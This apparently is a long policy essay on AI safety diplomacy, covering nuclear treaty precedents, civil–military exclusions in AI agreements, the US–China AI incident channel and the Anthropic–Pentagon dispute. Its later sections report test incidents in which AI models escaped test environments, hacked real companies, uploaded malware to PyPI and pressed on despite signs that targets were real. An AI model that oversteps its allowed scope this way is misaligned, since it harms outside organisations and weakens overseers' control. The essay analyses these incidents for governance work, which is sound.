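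The largest programme of this kind came after the Soviet collapse. From 1991 the United States paid to help Russia protect its warheads, supplying armoured blankets, stronger railway wagons and better fences for storage sites. The two sides argued at length over how much American inspectors could see at those sites, but Americans did work on the security of some of Russia's most sensitive military sites. Most of the work ended by early 2015, after relations broke down over Crimea. The programme suggests that countries can sometimes cooperate on safety without separating civil from military technology. This is easiest when one side can share a principle, or ordinary equipment such as fences, without revealing how its own weapons work.

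### Zaporizhzhia

The 1994 treaty is based on the assumption that each government controls its own power stations. Ukraine lost control of one on 4 March 2022, when Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in the south of the country. The plant has six reactors and is the largest in Europe. Its purpose is still civil, but Russian forces have held it ever since and have at times parked military vehicles in its turbine halls.

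Ukraine's regulator can no longer supervise the Zaporizhzhia plant. Under the convention each country reports on the plants within its jurisdiction. Russia now claims jurisdiction over the plant and tried to report on it at the April 2026 meeting. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) objected that only Ukraine was entitled to do so and that accepting a Russian report would undermine the whole review. The official summary records that "one Contracting Party" could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict, and it mentions the rival claims only in a footnote.

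Members had already argued over the summary report of the previous meeting in 2023. In the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Joint Statement* (2023), 40 countries and Euratom regretted that the report did not properly reflect the dangers every group had discussed. Because members adopt these reports by consensus, Russia can keep out wording it dislikes.

The IAEA could do more than the convention's members because both sides let it in. Its experts first reached Zaporizhzhia on 1 September 2022, and it has kept a team there since. The team reports publicly on the state of the equipment, the staffing and the shelling it hears. For most of the war, its members have been the only independent observers on the site.

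Their most practical help has concerned electricity. A reactor that has shut down still produces heat from radioactive decay, and pumps must keep water moving through it. The time before the water starts to boil if the pumps stop is roughly

*t* = *m* × *c* × Δ*T* / *P*,

where *m* is the mass of water, *c* is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree (4,190 joules), Δ*T* is the rise in temperature to boiling point and *P* is the heat output. Take 300 tonnes of water at 40 °C. An hour after shutdown a reactor of this size gives off about 30 megawatts, enough to boil the water in some 40 minutes. After four years the figure is nearer 0.3 megawatts, and the same water would take about three days. Much more fuel sits in the cooling ponds, but it also has much more water around it.

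The most useful safety measure was therefore to shut the reactors down and keep them off. The last one stopped generating power in September 2022, and all six have been in cold shutdown, with their water below boiling point, since 2024. The IAEA had urged cold shutdown and Ukraine's regulator had ordered it, but the Russian managers kept one reactor hot for months to supply steam and heating. Neither the agency nor the regulator could make them comply sooner.

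Fighting has repeatedly cut the power lines, leaving the plant to run its pumps on diesel generators. The agency has arranged local ceasefires so that crews can mend the lines. Sputnik's *Grossi Thanks Russia, Ukraine for Ceasefire to Repair ZNPP Power Supply* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, reports that crews restored the supply during one such truce in early September 2026. APA's *Grossi* (2026), from an Azerbaijani news agency, reports that the plant had again lost all outside power by mid-November and that Grossi warned the danger could grow in winter.

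The IAEA has not been able to protect the staff of the Zaporizhzhia plant. In July 2026 Grossi condemned the reported killing of its chief engineer (World Nuclear News, *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP*, 2026). The Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported that he condemned further deadly attacks on staff in November. Russia and Ukraine never both agreed to his 2022 proposal for a protected zone around the plant. Russian managers have at times kept the IAEA's experts out of parts of the site. After drones struck it in April 2024, the IAEA did not say who had launched them, and it might have lost the access it depends on if it had.

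Article 56 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids attacking a civil nuclear power station if the attack could release enough radiation to cause severe losses among civilians. A station can lose this protection if its electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The rule has no enforcement body of its own.

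Russia and Ukraine both still take part in the convention and attended the 2026 review, where Russia gave one of the three presentations in a session on strengthening national regulators. The next review meeting is due in April 2029. If the Zaporizhzhia plant is still in dispute then, the members will have to decide again who may report on it.

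## The civil–military line already drawn in AI diplomacy

Governments confined the 1994 nuclear safety treaty to civil power stations on land. Since 2024 they have made a similar choice about artificial intelligence. The main international texts on AI leave out its military uses, and the European ones also leave out much of national security. Diplomats discuss military AI in separate meetings, which have produced less agreement.

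### Four scope clauses

The United States drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. Resolution 78/265 encourages governments to support "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to help poorer countries benefit from it. The preamble limits that term throughout the resolution to AI systems "in the non-military domain". More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored the resolution. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI skills in developing countries, also limited to non-military AI, and the United States co-sponsored it.

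The Biden administration had practical reasons to leave military AI out of the resolution. It was already gathering signatures for its own declaration on the subject, which mainly its allies and partners had joined. The resolution also had to be tolerable to all 193 members to be adopted without a vote, and a paragraph on weapons would have given Russia, China or the Pentagon something to object to.

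On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two standing bodies on AI with resolution 79/325. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and summarise research on AI's benefits and risks each year. The other is a global dialogue where governments, companies and researchers discuss AI governance, with its first meetings set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The resolution limits both to the non-military domain, so the panel can review evidence that criminals use AI models to write malicious software but has no mandate to examine how armed forces use the same models. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations and needed a text that everyone could accept. The leading military powers did not want a UN panel to examine their weapons, while many developing countries cared more about access to the technology.

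The United States opposed the UN panel on AI even though military AI had been left out. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN that Washington rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, so its drafters had to define the limit more carefully. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company does the work. The word "exclusively" matters because companies sell many systems to both armies and civilians. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, describes how the rule should work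 in mixed cases.

| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company makes targeting software only for an army | No |
| A company sells the same translation system to hospitals and a defence ministry | Yes, the company must comply |
| The army then uses that translation system in a military operation | Not to the army's use |
| The police borrow a surveillance system made for the army | Yes, the police must ensure that it complies |

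The line therefore depends on a system's purpose, and a system can cross it in either direction without any change to its code. In nuclear safeguards, by contrast, inspectors track the material itself. Nobody has the job of checking that a defence ministry's use of an AI system is really military.

The European Commission left out purely military AI when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. National governments then widened the exclusion to cover defence and national security, with France among the most insistent. They relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". A recital in the Act also states that international law is a better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. Civil liberties groups and many members of the European Parliament opposed the national security exclusion, fearing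 that governments would use it to justify surveillance that the Act otherwise bans. The Parliament accepted it in the final deal in December 2023.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence treats national defence differently from national security. Under Article 3(4), matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty. Under Article 3(2), a country need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. A government could therefore choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services.

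The defence exclusion repeats, in almost the same words, one in the Council's founding statute of May 1949. The statute left out defence because most of the founders had just created NATO for that purpose and some of the others, such as Sweden and Ireland, were neutral. The national security exception came out of the negotiations, which included the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan as well as the Council's members, but not China or Russia. Governments with large intelligence services did not want a treaty body reviewing their methods.

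Military AI remains subject to law despite these exclusions. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, even when software selects the target, and many countries must review new weapons for legality before using them. But these rules do not require governments to test military AI systems against agreed standards or to report failures. Such duties have begun to develop in the civil texts.

### The military track

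The countries with the most military AI stopped endorsing the texts of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) as those texts became more specific. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short, non-binding call for responsible use. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

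The UN also has a military track. In December 2024 the General Assembly, again on a Dutch and South Korean proposal, adopted resolution 79/239, which affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The vote was 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. Russia has long argued that the subject belongs with a group of government experts in Geneva that has been discussing autonomous weapons since 2017. That group decides by consensus, so Russia can block a result.

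The United States and China did reach an understanding on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to promise the same. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). They also agreed that both countries should develop military AI carefully.

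The Lima wording is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers only the decision, not the information behind it. An AI system could still analyse the radar and satellite data that convince a president an attack is under way. Suppose such a system checks the data 10,000 times a year and gives a false alarm once in every 10,000 checks, or about once a year. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 a year, false alarms will outnumber true ones by about 1,000 to one. A leader told only that the system is right 99.99% of the time, and given a few minutes to respond, might easily believe the alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly dismissed a satellite warning of American missiles because he distrusted the new system and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles than it was reporting.

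The Lima statement has no means of verification. Neither government could easily prove that its command system contains no AI, and opening that system to inspectors would expose some of its most closely guarded secrets.

### From Geneva to New York

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

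In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released Mythos, an AI model whose unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks raised concern in Washington and Beijing. Trump met Xi in Beijing the next month. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two governments agreed after the summit to start new talks on AI safety but announced few details. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that the idea was discussed in May but had not yet been formalised. Both accounts could be right if the leaders agreed in principle and left the arrangements for later.

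American supporters of the talks also saw them as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an audience in San Francisco that July that Washington learned from dialogue where Chinese AI was heading. She asked how, without it, the United States could understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Chinese officials could reasonably use the talks to learn about American AI too, so both sides are likely to listen for military clues even if safety talks are meant to stay separate from military competition.

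On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who is responsible for economic policy, and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent described the proposal as a way to communicate rather than a treaty. Greer said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen those controls.

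Four days later a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI held under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Using the trade channel had some advantages, because the trade teams were on their eighth round of talks, knew each other and had deadlines to meet, whereas the diplomats who met in Geneva had never arranged a second session. But tariff negotiators do not run armed forces, intelligence agencies or AI laboratories, and linking AI to trade means that a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the safety talks.

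Bessent described the dangers he wanted to discuss without mentioning either government's weapons. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* quotes him as naming AI agents that run out of control and non-state actors, including those operating in cyberspace. Rivals can discuss these threats without admitting anything about their own plans. State hacking is harder to discuss because both governments do it and each wants the other to stop.

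### The incident channel

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. So the governments kept AI incidents and military crises in separate arrangements, even though one could turn into the other.

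The United States and China did not use the same name for the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", but Chinese statements kept referring to artificial intelligence. The difference could matter if an incident involved a fairly ordinary system, because a government that wanted to keep quiet could argue that the system was not superintelligent and that the channel therefore did not cover it.

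Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They do not limit either country's AI and include no verification or enforcement, which makes them easy to accept. Washington and Moscow adopted such measures during the Cold War. Their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, for example, gave their navies common signals and regular meetings without limiting the size of either fleet.

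Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements about the AI channel did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents also leaves the threshold to the government responsible, but it does list the kinds of facility it covers.

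Recent events show why the threshold matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The following month 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If a similar swarm from an American laboratory entered a Chinese ministry's network, Chinese security officials would see an intrusion from American computers and would need to know quickly whether Washington had ordered it. An alert would help only if the laboratory noticed the intrusion, told its own government promptly and was willing to share embarrassing details with a competitor's government. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector was missing from the plan.

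A Chinese recipient would also have to believe the alert. A government caught spying could blame a runaway agent, and the channel has no procedure for checking that story. The nuclear accident system avoided this problem because radiation detectors in other countries could confirm a large release. The traces left by an intrusion rarely show whether a person intended it.

Earlier lines of communication between the United States and China have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Keeping a channel civil has not always protected it either. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives,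 visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled several military dialogues and also suspended cooperation on climate change and drugs. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful about the AI channel because, in his view, it does not depend on trust. He argues that named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help both sides establish the facts early in a crisis.

### What happened in Shenzhen

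The promised November exchange was to take place around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China had not mentioned testing in its public summary of the September agreement. On 12 November the state newspaper China Daily supported the dialogue in an editorial but accused Washington of contradicting itself by asking for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. Four days later the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, including on Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad.

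Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They discussed AI, but the main announcement about it came afterwards and only from the American side. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his view that competition between the two countries would not affect the pledge.

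| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI dialogue |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Sharing ways to test models before release | Expected, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |
| Human control in general (November) | Bessent wanted human judgment to stay in command | Xi said AI must always stay under human control |
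| Humans in military AI decisions (November) | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |

In its official summary of the Shenzhen meeting, China's state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for better coordination against AI safety risks and that Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence. The summary left out the military pledge, perhaps because Beijing did not regard the conversation as an agreement or because it prefers to discuss military matters through its defence ministry. Chinese officials confirmed the Lima statement on nuclear weapons in 2024, so they do not always avoid the subject.

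Even in Bessent's version the pledge is loose. In one sentence he referred first to "any" military decision by AI and then to "major" actions, and the second wording would allow autonomous weapons in smaller ones. A person can be involved by approving a machine's list of targets, perhaps after a few seconds' thought. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons, so the American side may have given up very little. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

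It is less clear whether the AI dialogue itself took place. By early December, neither government appears to have reported a separate session in November or any agreed text on testing or alerts. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the next dialogue in the Chinese business magazine Caixin as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met quietly or counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Either way, two months after the Washington summit, the public knew no more about how the incident channel would operate.

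Trump's reluctance is one reason for the slow progress. When he and Xi agreed on the channel in September, he said he was unwilling to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Abiri pointed out that an alert system works only after something has gone wrong, and argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful model.

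### Agreement at a price

The UN's record suggests that leaving out military uses made agreement easier. The United States and China co-sponsored each other's resolutions on civil AI in 2024, but by 2026 neither would sign the summit document on military AI. The comparison is imperfect because the military texts asked for more specific commitments, and the US attitude to international rules changed when Trump returned to office in January 2025. The United States also voted against the scientific panel, which shows that a government can reject cooperation on civil AI too.

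The bilateral talks went ahead because Greer also excluded chip controls, probably the subject most likely to stop them. Beijing accepted the exclusion but did not drop its complaint about the controls, and the restrictions announced during the week of the Shenzhen summit show how little the dialogue protects China from such measures. A government has less reason to share anything valuable with a partner that it believes is holding back its industry and using safety talks to manage appearances.

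The civil texts leave out many of the uses that worry people most, including missile warning, target selection, autonomous weapons and hacking by intelligence agencies. In a 2021 position paper that Lonergan cites, China itself listed miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the risks of military AI. Armed forces also have reasons to take risks that a civil company would not, because a slower system may lose a battle. If a serious AI accident happens inside a military network, the UN panel will have no mandate to study it, and the European rules will not apply.

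The incident channel may be an exception to the civil–military split. Bessent proposed it for incidents that affect national security, and the published descriptions do not limit it to civil systems. If the two governments interpret its scope broadly, a military officer whose AI system has strayed into a Chinese network could also use it. If they interpret it narrowly, such a case would fall under the military memorandum, which they have agreed to sign but whose terms they have not published. Trump and Xi are next scheduled to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

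## Could AI safety be treated as a civil domain?

AI safety cooperation is joint or coordinated work to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control of AI systems. Diplomats have separated civil from military AI on paper, but keeping safety cooperation on the civil side also depends on how the technology works and what the partners share.

### One model for companies and armies

The two political scientists who described a "dead zone" for arms control forecast in 2023 that AI would fall into it. They expect any signs that an AI system is military to lie deep in its code, where outsiders could find them only with access to its inner workings. They also expect AI to become part of so many weapons and products that governments will refuse such access. They think these problems will remain even when people understand AI's capabilities much better.

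A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, does badly on all four measures of distinguishability. It is a large file of numbers, called weights, running on data-centre chips, and a visitor couldn't see whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to plan air strikes. Civil and military versions share most of their development, because the expensive part is training one general model that users then adapt. Running a copy on a closed network doesn't mark it as military, since a bank may do the same as an army. Converting the model to military use may take only new written instructions, whereas a shipyard would need months or years to turn a cargo ship into a warship.

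Developers can also add and remove safeguards without changing the underlying model. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products. Someone who examined only the public product would therefore learn little about what the developer, or its government, could do with the same model.

AI is already used in both military and civilian work. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that American defence and intelligence agencies used the company's Claude models for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Ordinary companies also use Claude to write software. A foreign inspector who found a way to make the model fail might learn how to disrupt all of this work, while an inspector at a nuclear power station learns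 little about the host country's armed forces.

Under its policy of military–civil fusion, China's government tries to move technology and skills between civil industry and the armed forces. Xi Jinping has chaired a Communist Party commission on it since 2017, and China's national AI plan of that year applied the policy to AI. Foreign researchers disagree about how well it works, because Chinese companies and military buyers don't always cooperate as the plans intend. American officials still have reason to suspect that what a Chinese laboratory learns may reach the army. Amodei said that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Communist Party, some of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

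Chinese officials have reason for the same suspicion, since American companies sell frontier models to the Pentagon. Knowledge can also pass between the two countries without any agreement. In 2024, researchers at Chinese military institutions described a military intelligence chatbot they had built on Llama, a model the American company Meta had released for anyone to download.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

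In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, went to court over what Claude, a general-purpose model, may be used for. Anthropic prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Fortune (2026) reported that the company enforced these limits through its contracts and through safeguards built into the models, and that the Pentagon wanted to use the models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in February. He also said that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, so both sides agreed that the armed forces should have the model.

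In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. When Hegseth threatened this step, Amodei said the government had never before applied the label to an American company. In late August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's views, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic petitioned the court on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s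 Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case.

This dispute makes splitting cooperation by user look unrealistic. If the Pentagon treats a supplier's limits on two uses as a security risk, it is unlikely to let a treaty reserve a leading model for civilians. A Chinese negotiator would have little reason to rely on an American company's terms of use, since the US government has tried to remove them.

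The dispute also shows that safety research can have direct military value. Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models are not reliable enough, and he said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve them. If American and Chinese scientists worked out how to make AI agents reliable in hospitals, they would also weaken the case against using such agents in weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a mathematical model of technology races in which spending more on safety can increase the danger by encouraging rivals to deploy less mature systems sooner.

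### Four risks in four kinds of safety work

Some safety research improves a model's abilities directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Developers use the method to make models refuse harmful requests, but it also makes models better at following instructions, including military ones.

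Bucknall and colleagues grouped the risks of working with a rival on AI safety into four kinds. Cooperation could advance the global frontier of AI, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then assessed these risks in four areas that people had already proposed for cooperation.

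| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping the rival | Exposing secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Unlikely if it only confirms known facts | Small if limited to facts both sides know | Inspectors might see chips and security systems | A backdoor could hide cheating |
| Shared protocols | Little, since they record existing practice | Little | Little if they avoid sensitive subjects | No access to systems, but states may bend standards to suit their firms |
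| Infrastructure | Tools and computing power can also improve models | Possible, but partners can see how shared systems are used | Possible if built on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or backdoors |
| Evaluations | Little directly, though developers may train towards a test | Methods of drawing out a model's best performance are reusable | Serious for hacking and weapons tests | Joint tests may give access to models |

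Research can advance the frontier of AI without giving a rival a relative gain. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced residual networks, a design that lets engineers train much deeper neural networks. Engineers everywhere could use it, so China did not gain a lead just because the work took place there. Such an advance can still be unwelcome, because it gives everyone stronger models whether or not anyone has learned to control them.

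Verification research is fairly well suited to civil cooperation because it is meant to confirm a claim that someone has already made. If a developer says it used no more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model, a method for checking that figure need not reveal the weights or the training recipe. Similarly, members of the Open Skies Treaty flew over each other's territory with certified cameras of agreed resolution, so every government knew in advance how much a flight could show.

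The case for treating AI safety as a civil domain is weakest where cooperation involves equipment. Researchers who want to build a check into a chip may need to know a great deal about the chip, and inspectors in a data centre may learn how its owner protects it. One side could also design a flaw into the checking method and later use it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find faults.

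Shared protocols carry less risk because they mostly contain what both sides already know. They include safety frameworks, in which a developer says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. American, European and Chinese companies have all made such commitments. Governments could also agree on how strongly developers should protect their weights without describing their own defences, just as countries share encryption standards but keep their keys secret.

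The risk of cooperating on infrastructure depends on what the partners build. Britain's AI safety institute publishes Inspect, a software package for testing models, and sharing it reveals little. But a jointly owned computing cluster could train a military model as easily as run a safety experiment.

Evaluations, which measure what a model can do, vary even more. Rivals could safely compare tests for false or biased answers. To test whether a model can attack a power grid, they might have to reveal how their own grids work. They would also need techniques for drawing out the model's full ability, which are valuable in themselves. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into some reasoning models. Weapons developers can also use a good test to measure their progress.

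These rankings are expert judgement. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure leaks from past projects, and they say their list of risks may be incomplete and they did not investigate the benefits of each area. None of the 22 researchers worked at a Chinese institution, and Chinese experts might, for instance, worry more about verification tools based on American chips. Protocols may also look safe partly because they offer little that is new to either side. Since the paper came out in 2025, AI agents have broken into real companies during tests, which has made hacking evaluations more sensitive.

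### An alert about a test that went wrong

A break-in by AI models shows how hard it can be to separate a safety warning from military information. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

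Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found six runs in which Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped when it concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real.

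Anthropic has not said which countries the victims were in. If one had been a Chinese ministry and Washington had used the new incident channel to warn Beijing, the ministry would have needed to know when the agent entered, how it got in and what it took. Describing the method would have told Chinese engineers what the model could do. The methods in Anthropic's cases were mostly basic, such as guessing weak passwords, but OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape. Explaining such a flaw would help Chinese engineers protect their own systems, but could also help them attack any system that still had it.

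The warning might also have to say that the attacker was a model nobody outside the company knew about, and that it could work alone for a long time. The runs in Anthropic's cases lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The tests ran without the usual filters, so they indicated what the models could do for an army that also removed the filters.

A government would have to weigh this loss against the danger of saying nothing. Let *q* be the chance that the other government finds the intrusion and traces it to its source, and *M* the harm if it then mistakes the accident for an attack. Let *R* be the cost of what a warning reveals, and *d* the chance that the other government disbelieves the warning and treats the intrusion as an attack anyway. Silence costs *qM* on average, and a warning costs *R* + *dM*, so a warning is the better choice when

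(*q* − *d*) × *M* > *R*.

If *M* is 100, *R* is 5 and *d* is 0.1, the government should warn whenever *q* is above 0.15. These numbers are only illustrative. Nuclear accidents are easier to deal with because *q* is close to 1 after a large release of radiation, which foreign instruments will detect. A quiet intrusion probably has a much lower *q*. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

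The calculation leaves out some reasons to warn. A government that warns others may get warnings in return, and it may want the victim to repair the damage. The result also changes if a company is going to publish anyway, because its government then loses very little by giving a private warning a few days earlier. Anthropic described the incidents publicly three days after notifying the victims and later released the full record of the PyPI attack.

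A fast channel would not have helped much in these cases, because the company did not know the incidents had happened. Its search started on 23 July and found the three incidents the next day, but the earliest dated from April. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. By the time Anthropic told PyPI about the uploaded program, PyPI's own security system had long since removed it.

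The first explanation of an incident may also be wrong. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, because the models had apparently treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that the models had read the evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task, and had been reckless. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A warning sent to Beijing in July would have given the milder explanation in good faith, and the September correction might then have made the warning look like a lie. An early warning should therefore describe what happened and leave the cause for later.

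The test is also hard to classify as civil or military. A private company ran it, partly to decide which safeguards its civil products needed, but the task was hacking. Government bodies run similar tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A military cyber unit could run the same test and have the same accident, but an agreement limited to civil users would not cover that unit.

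Beijing could not easily check the warning either. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its records and staff for an investigation, but METR is also American. An accurate warning would be most useful in a crisis over Taiwan, but Chinese officials would then have even less reason to believe that an American AI agent had entered their network by mistake.

### A shared standard for reporting incidents

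Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident without revealing any particular incident. Bucknall and colleagues list this among the shared protocols that governments could develop. They note that existing incident databases rely on news articles and so miss incidents that companies keep private. A common standard would set the type and size of incident that developers must report, what the report must include and who should receive it.

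Choosing the threshold is harder than it sounds. The incidents of 2026 would count under some plausible definitions and not under others.

| Possible threshold | Anthropic's incidents | OpenAI's Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| A model enters an outside system without permission | Yes | Yes |
| A model exploits a flaw to escape its test environment | No, the connection was already open | Yes |
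| An incident is serious enough to affect national security | Unclear | Unclear |

The broadest threshold is the easiest to apply, because investigators can establish whether a model entered a system without deciding how much harm it did. It would produce more reports, but probably not an unmanageable number, since Anthropic's first search found about one such run in every 23,500. The standard would also have to specify how thoroughly developers must search their records, or a company could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

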